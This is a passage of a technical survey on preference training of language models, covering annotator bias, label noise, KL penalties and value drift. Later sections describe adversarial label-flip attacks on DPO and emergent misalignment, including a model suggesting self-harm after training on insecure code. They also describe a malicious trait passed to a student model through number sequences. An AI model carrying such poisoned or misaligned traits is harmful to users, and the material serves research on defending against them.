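Real annotators show a similar tendency to favour longer answers. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) examined 30,847 judgments by 227 people in the MultiPref dataset. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators chose the longer one 73% of the time. Some of those longer answers were surely better, but we can't tell how many from the votes alone. If we add a constant to every annotator's bias towards length and subtract it from the reward for length, the predicted labels are exactly the same.

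### How DPO amplifies a shared bias

To measure the effect of a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues signed answers from UltraFeedback with first names that earlier studies had used to signal gender and race. They simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured women's names and Black-coded names. In pairs that differed only in the name, the labels favoured women's names about 72% of the time and Black-coded names about 67%.

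The reference model signed with each group of names about equally often. After DPO with β = 0.1, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model put 96% of its probability on women's names and 99% on Black-coded ones. The optimum for the bias towards women's names is even more extreme, at odds of about 13,000 to 1, so stopping training before the model reached it limited this bias more than the KL penalty did.

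LoRA gave no protection. On the same model, a rank-32 adapter reached 95% and 99% at the learning rate where LoRA best matched full fine-tuning, and more than 99% on both at four times that rate. This check used one random seed, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA gave nearly the same result over three seeds.

Their remedy, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), gives the bias a parameter of its own, outside the policy. The loss for a label from annotator k is

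−log σ(z + θ_k d),

where d is 1 if only the labelled winner has the attribute, −1 if only the loser has it, and 0 otherwise. Training fits θ_k along with the policy. In the length example, θ would be 0.85. At the start of training, a win for the longer answer then has a gradient weight of σ(−0.85) = 0.30, and a win for the shorter one has 0.70. Since 70% × 0.30 equals 30% × 0.70, the equally good pairs no longer pull the policy towards length.

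On the signed answers, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift DPO caused. On MultiPref, DPO lengthened the Qwen model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Both policies ended with a KL divergence of 0.033 per token from the reference model. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure of how much of a bias the policy has learned.

BA-DPO corrects only for attributes that a developer names in advance. When Ferrara and colleagues named gender but not race, the policy still put 99% of its probability on Black-coded names, and the correction removed only 28% of the gender shift. Developers must also decide how much of a shared preference to count as bias, because the labels do not determine this. The default target is the attribute's frequency in the reference model's answers.

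### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

R-DPO, an older method, adds a fixed length penalty to the DPO loss. At its published strength, it cut the Qwen model's answers on MultiPref to 138 tokens, while the share with Markdown formatting rose from 62% under DPO to 70%. The annotators had favoured Markdown about as strongly as length.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Reward Bias Substitution* and showed it in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model, with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 and a length penalty of up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The table compares runs with no length penalty to runs with the strongest one, each averaged over four seeds.

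| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy where they were, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. Shorter answers may also give the model less room to work towards the right one, so overconfidence may not explain all of the lost accuracy. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

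Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can rule out such a failure, even if the evaluator knows the true rewards. They construct four reference models for which every test score is the same. Training them on the same corrected reward leads to four different outcomes: a clean improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a substitution that lowers true reward, and an overcorrection. To tell these outcomes apart, an evaluator needs answers from the trained policies and has to measure their true quality and any biases other than the one the developer targeted. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all of this evidence.

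One of those corrections adjusts reward scores for length after training. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on one set of prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models tended to give shorter answers higher scores after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was larger in magnitude than before.

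### Treating a few labels as outliers

Developers often don't know which attribute to correct. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume instead that only a few labels are badly wrong, for whatever reason. Their method, R3M, gives each pair its own error term δ and charges for using it:

−log σ(gap + δ) + λ|δ|,

where the gap is the learned reward of the labelled winner minus that of the loser. In the DPO version, z takes its place.

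For a fixed reward model, the best error term is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0).

Increasing δ from zero lowers the first part of the loss at a rate of σ(−gap) and raises the second at a rate of λ. The error term therefore stays at exactly zero unless the model gives the labelled winner a probability below 1 − λ. A squared penalty would add almost nothing to the loss near zero, so every pair would get some error term. With λ = 0.6, the threshold is 40%. If the model gives a labelled winner a probability of 5%, its gap is −2.94, δ becomes 2.54, and the pair's gradient weight falls from 0.95 to 0.60. R3M thus limits an outlier's influence on training but does not eliminate it.

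The guarantee for R3M bounds the squared error of the reward by a multiple of (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted pairs, m the number of prompt–answer combinations and n the number of pairs. If 20% of labels are wrong, s/n stays at 0.2 however much data there is. The theorem also supports the error terms less than it appears to, because it sets the penalty on each pair's error term δ to 1. A δ is nonzero only if σ(−gap) exceeds the penalty, and σ(−gap) is always below 1, so every δ is zero and the guarantee describes an ordinary reward model with bounded rewards.

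R3M can make a shared bias worse. A reward model that has learned the preference for longer answers assigns a probability of only 30% to labels that favour the shorter of two equally good answers. With λ = 0.6, R3M treats these labels as outliers, and the learned preference for longer answers rises from 70% to 74%.

Bukharin and colleagues first tested R3M on simulated robots, measuring each policy's return as a share of what training on the true reward achieves. One kind of error followed a pattern because the simulated annotators gave most weight to the last moments of each clip. When this bias was strongest, R3M raised the return on a running task from 0.69 to 0.79. The researchers also reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest true reward gaps. With 6% of pairs reversed on the running task, the standard loss did slightly better, at 0.94 to R3M's 0.90. With 25% reversed, both methods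 failed, at 0.09 and 0.21.

They then trained Llama-2 7B on human preferences without adding flips, and Claude 3 Sonnet compared the answers with those of the starting model.

| Method | Win rate, HH-RLHF dialogues | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with dropout | 61.9% | 53.9% |
| IPO | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| DPO on filtered data | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| R3M with DPO | 64.1% | 62.1% |

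Each figure comes from 800 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so R3M's lead over DPO is probable but not certain. R3M gave an error term to 10.8% of the summary pairs but only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs, although other studies estimate that about a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset, are wrong. Most of those errors were evidently not outliers under the fitted model.

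### Flips chosen by an attacker

An attacker can choose which labels to flip so that the errors all push the policy towards a chosen target. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* analyses defences for policies that are linear in fixed features. If v is the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, the correct label pulls the weights along v with strength βσ(−z), and the flipped label pulls them the opposite way with strength βσ(z). These strengths add up to β, so a flip changes the gradient by β‖v‖ at every stage of training. The defender can compute this change in advance without knowing which labels are wrong.

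Trim-K, the simpler defence, takes an upper limit K on the number of flipped labels and removes the K pairs with the highest impact. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Both lose information, because the pairs whose answers differ most are also the ones where a correct label provides the most information.

The paper also adds a squared penalty of strength λ on distance from the reference weights. The attacked policy's weights then end up no further from those of clean DPO than

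(Δ + λR)/(μ + λ),

where Δ bounds the gradient error from trimming and from the remaining flips, μ is the smallest curvature of the loss, and R limits how far either training run moves. The penalty adds curvature in the denominator, which makes the policy harder to push, and bias in the numerator, because clean DPO has no such penalty.

With Δ = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 10 without a penalty, 1.8 with λ = 0.1 and 1.1 with λ = 1. Increasing λ never brings the bound below R, and if Δ/μ is already smaller than R, any penalty increases the bound. A very strong penalty guarantees only that the attacked policy stays at the reference model, which is at most R from the clean policy.

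The experiments used 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers, flipped 30% of the labels, and measured the KL divergence between the policy DPO learned from clean data and the policy learned from attacked data. When the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the best case for trimming because trimming removes precisely the flipped pairs. Adding the squared penalty made both defences worse.

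When the attacker instead chose flips to steer the policy towards a target, the penalty helped. DPO with the penalty reached 0.130, and trimming improved this only to 0.118. In both cases the defender knew the exact number of flips. With fewer flips, the defences could do more harm than the attack by losing information.

### Labels from a weaker model

Errors also follow a pattern when a weak model labels data for a stronger one, because its mistakes reflect what it can't do. Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), fine-tuned a small model from the GPT-4 family on correct labels, had it label new data, and fine-tuned a larger model on the results. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

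(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0%. On 22 text-classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy there often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

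To discourage such copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which trains the student towards

(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own verdict,

with the verdict rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 70% chance of being right and the student leans against it. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5%, so the student trains towards its own view. Label smoothing would have moved the target towards 50% instead. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on the classification tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, whose own verdicts were presumably less reliable.

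A later study found that the confidence loss helped much less on preference data. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) used it with α = 0.2 to train GPT-2 models on judgements of harmlessness, and it improved the students only slightly. Reverse cross-entropy, in which the student's probabilities weight the logarithm of the supervisor's, did consistently better than the standard form. In the reversed form, an uncertain label has little effect on the student.

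Burns and colleagues also tried heavier weight decay, more dropout, LoRA at several ranks and averaging the weights over training. None clearly improved on plain fine-tuning, though the team did not tune them fully. The kind of error in the labels mattered more. In a test with simple classifiers on fixed features, a student trained on randomly flipped labels became far more accurate than the labels. When the same number of errors came from a weak classifier that the student could imitate exactly, the student was hardly more accurate than that classifier.

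In the most extreme test, every prompt included the supervisor's verdict, so copying it was trivial. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

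## What a penalised objective tells the model to value

A KL penalty changes the optimal policy, π*, even when every label is correct. The formula for π* includes the reference probabilities as a factor, so the probabilities the trained model gives to responses depend on β and the reference model as well as the labels.

### A three-answer example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

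| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Optimum, β = 5 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The reward ranking is the same in every row, and C always gains the most relative to its reference probability. But the policy's most likely answer changes from A to C when β falls below 2/log 7, about 1.03. The probabilities follow the same order as the rewards only when β is below 0.80. At β = 1, the policy still gives the worst answer 35% of the time, and more accurate rewards would not change that.

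Each β gives a different target, but all the targets lie on one path from the reference model to the policy that always gives C. Everywhere on this path, the log-odds of C over A have moved exactly twice as far from their reference values as those of B over A. The rewards determine the path, and β determines where the target lies on it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that each penalised optimum has the highest average reward of any policy with the same or smaller KL divergence from the reference model.

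Wrong labels can also change which response the policy gives most often. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would shrink the reward gap between A and C from 2 to about 1. At β = 1, the policy would then give A 53% of the time and C only 21%, although the learned rewards would still rank C first.

### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. At β = 1, the evidence favours C over A by 7.4 to 1, which just outweighs the prior odds of 7 to 1 for A, but at β = 5 it favours C by only 1.5 to 1.

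On this reading, a larger β means less trust in the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update on the evidence and a weak one as treating the evidence as nearly certain. Halving β has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice, and so does resetting the reference model once.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward, because they would not want a policy that gives only the best answer. They also point to a method that trains a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning and gets comparable results, which suggests to them that the target matters more than reward maximisation. They concede that their account is little help in choosing settings such as β.

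One objection is that what the reference model tends to write is not evidence of what people want. An answer may be common in the training text because it is conventional or easy to write. If the reward is right, the policy should give the best answer, and a developer who wants variety can reward it directly. The usual reply is that no learned reward is accurate for every answer. Text written by people already contains much of what they know and accept, so keeping the policy close to it protects against errors in the reward on unfamiliar answers.

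The reply is stronger for grammar and common sense than for contested opinions, where there is no particular reason to think the most common view in the training text is right. It also doesn't justify keeping β fixed. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior matters less as evidence accumulates, but at a fixed β the reference model has the same influence after a million labels as after a thousand. The analysis of χPO avoids this problem because the best β in that analysis halves when the amount of data quadruples.

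### Matching people's preferences

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the prior because it distorts the proportions of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one suggestion and 40% prefer another, Xiao and colleagues want the model to give them in those proportions. At β = 1, the trained policy's odds are the odds from people's preferences multiplied by the reference model's odds. If the reference model gives the more popular suggestion 1% of the time, the policy will give it only 1.5% of the time. If the reference model never gives it, no finite reward can make the policy give it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. A perfect reward model doesn't prevent it, and neither does replacing KL with another divergence of the same family, because the reference probabilities remain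 in the formula.

They derive a regulariser that removes this bias. It adds a term R(π) to the reward of each answer, where π is the answer's probability under the policy. At the optimum, the quantity

r + R(π) + πR′(π)

must be the same for every answer. The policy matches people's preferences if π is proportional to e^r, which means that r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating gives

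πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0,

whose solution is R = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over answers, −log π is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The result is the same as a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. In the three-answer example, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%.

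This regulariser failed when Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and the entropy term rewards the policy for spreading its probability over them. The trained model's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore used −log π only for answers whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. The reference model still determines which answers count as normal language, but differences in its probabilities for those answers no longer affect the regulariser.

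They tested this version on HH-RLHF with β = 1 and measured the KL divergence between the policy's preferences within pairs of answers and the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the Llama model's average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and the model's measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the regulariser is supposed to raise entropy. The divergence also depends on the probabilities of two exact texts, and longer texts are usually far less probable, so some of the bias it detects may concern length rather than opinion.

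A matching policy also reproduces label errors. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, an answer that only 10% of people prefer would appear 26% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want to use matching only for prompts without a single correct answer, which limits the harm but requires someone to decide which prompts those are.

### Loss of diversity

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of diversity after reinforcement learning to the objective's target distribution, in which small reward gaps become large differences in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 makes one about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

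*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This is compatible with the earlier result, despite appearing to contradict it, since a probability above zero can be extremely small. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, the policy gives A about once in 69 million answers.

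Diversity can also be low when several answers are equally good. If B and C had the same reward, B would stay twice as likely as C at every β, because the penalty preserves the reference model's odds between them. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but rare answers. Here, adding β log 2 to the reward of C would make the two answers equally likely. They found that their method increased diversity without lowering quality in both language models and models that design molecules.

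The same adjustment could be dangerous with rewards learned from noisy labels, because a rare bad answer that the reward model overrates would become as likely as the best common answers. χPO does the opposite by limiting the probability of rare answers.

Repeated training can reduce diversity further. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses IPO run over several rounds, in which each round's policy helps to generate the next round's data and update its reference model. If people's preferences rank the answers consistently, large updates can drive the policy towards a single answer. If the preferences form a cycle, the policy can oscillate indefinitely.

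### When disagreement counts as error

Suppose that 80% of people really prefer answer X to answer Y, and that every label is correct. A developer who uses rDPO and assumes a flip rate of 20% will infer a preference of

(0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 100%.

The correction treats every preference for Y as a labelling error. If everyone preferred X and 20% of the labels were flipped, the data would look the same and the correction would be right. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous labels are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

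The next table shows what each loss does with the same 80/20 split if the reference model gives X and Y equal probability.

| Loss | Target z | Probability of Y, β = 1 | Probability of Y, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.30 | 43% | 4.7% |
| Smoothing, ε = 20% | 0.75 | 32% | 0.05% |
| DPO | 1.39 | 20% | 0.0001% |
| rDPO, ε = 20% | no limit | 0% | 0% |

At β = 1, DPO reproduces the 80/20 split in the labels exactly. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it nearly eliminates the minority's answer, even without noise correction. IPO and smoothing preserve more of the minority's answer, but they would preserve just as much if those 20% of labels were careless mistakes.

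The noise model that Chowdhury and colleagues use allows for real differences of opinion, but only if the assumed ε excludes them. A developer who estimates ε from how often annotators disagree will include them. Even an ε of 10% would turn the 80% preference into 87.5%.

Some researchers try to separate the two kinds of conflict. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a quality grade for each answer as well as a preference label. The method counts it as an error when the preferred answer has the lower grade, and as disagreement when annotators give different grades but rank the answers the same way. This finds labels that contradict their own grades, but the definition of disagreement leaves out people who sincerely rank the answers the other way round. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable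 answers to a single target.

### One policy for people who disagree

Correct labels also carry little information about how strongly each person cares. Gölz and colleagues study the consequences with a model in which each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1. A person chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(b(u₁ − u₂)), where b measures how sharply choices follow utilities and is unrelated to the penalty strength β.

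Suppose b = 5, and 20% of people assign answer X a utility of 1 and answer Y a utility of 0, while the other 80% assign X a utility of 0 and Y a utility of 0.1. The minority chooses X 99% of the time and the majority chooses Y 62% of the time. Each answer therefore wins about half of the comparisons, even though the average utility is 0.20 for X and 0.08 for Y.

Gölz and colleagues call the resulting loss distortion. It is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

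(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)),

however many people take part. At b = 5 this is about 2.5, close to the ratio in the example.

RLHF can do much worse than this bound, and a KL limit can be the reason. Suppose b = 10 and there are three answers, one popular, one passable and one niche. Nearly everyone values them at 1, 0.1 and 0 respectively, but one person in 5,000 values the niche answer at 1 and the others at 0. The passable and niche answers both almost always lose to the popular one, but the niche answer's few supporters make it win slightly more often than the passable one does. If nearly all comparisons involve the popular answer, the reward model ranks the niche answer above the passable one, although the passable one has 500 times its average utility.

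Without a KL limit this mistake would be harmless, because the policy would give the popular answer. But suppose the reference model almost never gives the popular answer and divides its probability evenly between the other two. A KL limit of log 2 then restricts the policy almost entirely to those two, and it gives the niche answer nearly every time. The example requires comparisons between answers very unlike the reference model's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the reference model generates the answers that people compare.

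They also show that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), achieves the best possible distortion with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the limit would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it does this without learning a reward.

Part of the remaining loss comes from giving everyone the same policy. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that can depend on which groups a user belongs to, and they extend the NLHF guarantee to every group at once. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF. The method needs a list of groups in advance and helps most when the members of a group want the same thing.

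### Why weight limits have no such formula

The formula for π* assumes, as Xiao and colleagues state, that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. LoRA can violate the first assumption, and early stopping violates the second. Weight decay acts on the weights, and different weights can produce the same answer probabilities, so its effect on the target depends on how the network is built.

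Suppose an adapter in the three-answer example can only raise or lower B and C together, so that B always remains twice as likely as C. At β = 1, the best policy it can represent gives A 38% of the time, B 41% and C 21%. B is now the most likely answer, which cannot happen at any β when the policy is unrestricted. A real adapter can change the model in far more ways, but similar answers still share weights, and nobody can write down the resulting target in advance.

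*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in settings where every answer is either valid or invalid. The ideal policy would give only valid answers, in the same proportions as the reference model, but the model may be unable to represent that policy exactly. A policy that repeats a few valid answers is easier to represent, and the paper predicts that a small β will push training towards such policies. The loss of diversity can then be greater than the formula for π* implies.

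Early stopping also follows a different path from the KL penalty. Suppose the policy has a separate score for each of the three answers, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and plain gradient ascent on the average reward adjusts these scores. The first step raises the log-odds of C over A by 0.44 times the learning rate and the log-odds of B over A by 0.40 times. Under the KL penalty, the log-odds of C over A would rise twice as much as those of B over A. The gradient for each answer's score is proportional to the answer's current probability, so a short run favours a good but rare answer like C less than the KL penalty does.

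These differences may matter little for overall quality. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. It cites a finding that the penalty increases the learned reward at a given divergence but not the true reward.

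## Measured effects of penalties on learned values

The formula for π* describes the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how the stances and dispositions of real models changed during training, and most varied a penalty. None varied the share of flipped preference labels. They trained models on ordinary data or on data that consistently taught one stance or a harmful trait, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of wrong labels.

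### How far preference training moves a stance

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's values by the stances it takes on contested topics. The researchers drew 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Drift is the change in the average probability of a stance over a stage of training. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and found 92% agreement.

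Supervised fine-tuning, which came before preference training, changed stances quickly. Llama-3-3B became more neutral on immigration (+0.38) after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and more supportive (+0.15) after training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset. Each shift matched the most common stance in the dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

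Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed stances much less. According to Bhatia and colleagues, this is because the two answers in most pairs take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or style, so the labels contain little information about values.

A larger model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer is always marked as preferred, and in the other the opposing answer is. The table shows the drift on immigration for Llama-3-3B, starting from the WildChat model.

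| Method | Penalty towards the reference model | UltraFeedback: support | Support always wins: support | Opposition always wins: opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | β = 0.05 | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | β = 0.1 | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | none | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |

With the same β, DPO barely changed support for immigration on UltraFeedback but raised it by 0.53 on the constructed pairs. This penalty strength therefore did not prevent a large change in values when the labels consistently favoured one value.

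The penalty partly explains PPO's small drift on these pairs, because a smaller β allowed more drift. But the comparison between methods doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. SimPO has no reference penalty and still drifted far less than DPO on the constructed pairs. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the other two, so DPO could take steps about 20 times as large. Bhatia and colleagues instead attribute SimPO's smaller drift to its target margin, beyond which its gradient fades. However, changing the margin made little difference to the drift, which suggests that the margin isn't the main reason.

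They also found that DPO drifted further with a larger β, although its optimum implies that it should drift less. The larger initial gradient at a high β may explain part of this.

The starting model also mattered. Starting from models trained on Alpaca, PPO with the same penalty raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, compared with 0.31 for DPO. However, the paper reports identical drifts for Llama and Qwen in this setting, so at least one set of figures is presumably a mistake. If the figures are right for either model, one possible reason the starting model mattered is that PPO can only reinforce answers written by the model being trained. A model trained on WildChat mostly stays neutral, so it seldom writes an opposing answer for PPO to reinforce.

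Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and moves it only partway towards others. Their results support this better for Qwen-3-4B than for Llama-3-3B. Starting from WildChat, Qwen-3-4B drifted further towards support than towards opposition on 9 of the 11 topics, but Llama-3-3B drifted further towards opposition on 6. For both, the reference model is the supervised fine-tuned model, so a strong penalty preserves the stances from that stage, whether or not anyone chose them.

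The two versions of the constructed dataset are mirror images, so each is equivalent to the other with all its labels flipped. The experiment did not test flip rates between 0% and 100%. If the model treated all pairs on a topic alike, randomly flipping 20% of the labels would lower DPO's target margin from infinity to (log 4)/0.1, or 13.9, at β = 0.1. That margin would still multiply the odds of the favoured stance by about a million. Random flips at this rate should therefore slow the drift without changing its direction.

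### Defences against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In one case, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples at a time of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. GPT-4o-mini then judged the model's answers to general questions and to unseen questions from the training subject. Bad answers to the general questions show broad misalignment. Bad answers on the training subject show that the model learned what the data taught, so a method that reduces both may simply have weakened the training. The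 main defences were:

- A KL penalty of strength λ, computed on the training examples.
- A penalty on hidden activations, which charges for the squared distance between the two models' internal states at every fifth layer.
- Persona steering, which adds a vector associated with "evil" answers to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The vector already supplies the trait, so the weights have less reason to change in that direction.
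- Mixed-in safety data, which adds 5% harmless examples. A refined version chooses examples that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than the original model does, and leaves out refusals.

The table gives averages over the four datasets, with λ = 0.1 for the KL penalty.

| Defence | General questions: misaligned | General questions: incoherent | Training subject: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
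| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Random safety data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected safety data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed 92% of broad misalignment and 46% of narrow misalignment. On some datasets, a weaker penalty reduced broad misalignment with less effect on narrow misalignment. With λ = 0.03, broad misalignment from the code data fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, while the share of bad answers about code fell only from 51.6% to 50.2%. On medical advice, the same setting halved broad misalignment and left narrow misalignment unchanged. At λ = 0.3, the model trained on medical advice gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it had also learned little of the harmful advice.

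This pattern suggests that the penalty does more than weaken training. But Kaczér and colleagues did not compare it with a shorter run without a penalty, and most of their scores come from single runs.

The activation penalty had almost no effect, but this is weak evidence against penalties of that kind. The results hardly changed when its strength rose from 0.01 to 1, so even the strongest setting may have been too weak to have an effect. Another defence used a system prompt during training that described the model as an evil assistant. This lowered broad misalignment only to 11.5% on average.

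The defences ranked somewhat differently on the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. Average broad misalignment was 30.3% without a defence, 4.5% with selected safety data, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 0.6% with persona steering. Safety data still interfered least with what the model learned about the training subject.

The KL penalty's effect on harmless tasks depended on how far the task departed from what the original model already did. Kaczér and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with redefined symbols, for example with plus and times exchanged. Plain fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on these problems, but with the KL penalty accuracy stayed at 0 or 1%. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, accuracy was 48% with the penalty and 37% without it. On questions in Faroese, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

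In reinforcement learning on school maths, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% without a defence. It reached 88% with a KL penalty of 0.1 and 78% with 0.3, but fell to 61% with 1.0, below its starting point. Persona steering, the best defence against broad misalignment in supervised training, prevented any improvement at its weakest setting and lowered accuracy to 38% at the strength used in the main comparison. Mixing in safety data did not reduce the gain.

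Limits on the weights offered little protection against emergent misalignment. All of the supervised runs used LoRA at rank 32 with a weight decay of 0.01, and earlier researchers had produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters in only a few layers. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kaczér and colleagues, showed that a model needs a smaller change in its weights to become broadly misaligned than to misbehave only on the training subject. A penalty on the size of that change could therefore favour the broader, more dangerous misalignment. Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brings it back.

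### A trait hidden in number sequences

A model (the student) can also acquire a trait by training on seemingly unrelated data generated by another model that has the trait (the teacher). This is called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) prompted a teacher to be malicious, had it write number sequences and removed visible traces of the prompt from them. They then trained a student on the sequences for ten epochs. Both models started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

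Before training, none of the student's answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned. The next table shows the results after training, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL, strength 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL, strength 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, strength 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| KL, strength 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
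| KL, strength 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Corridor | 6.5% | 99.9% |

The strongest KL penalty removed most of the transferred trait but lowered accuracy by 12.3 points compared with unpenalised training. The penalty also limits the changes that the number task requires. Accuracy seems to have been measured on the training sequences, so part of this drop may reflect weaker memorisation rather than less skill.

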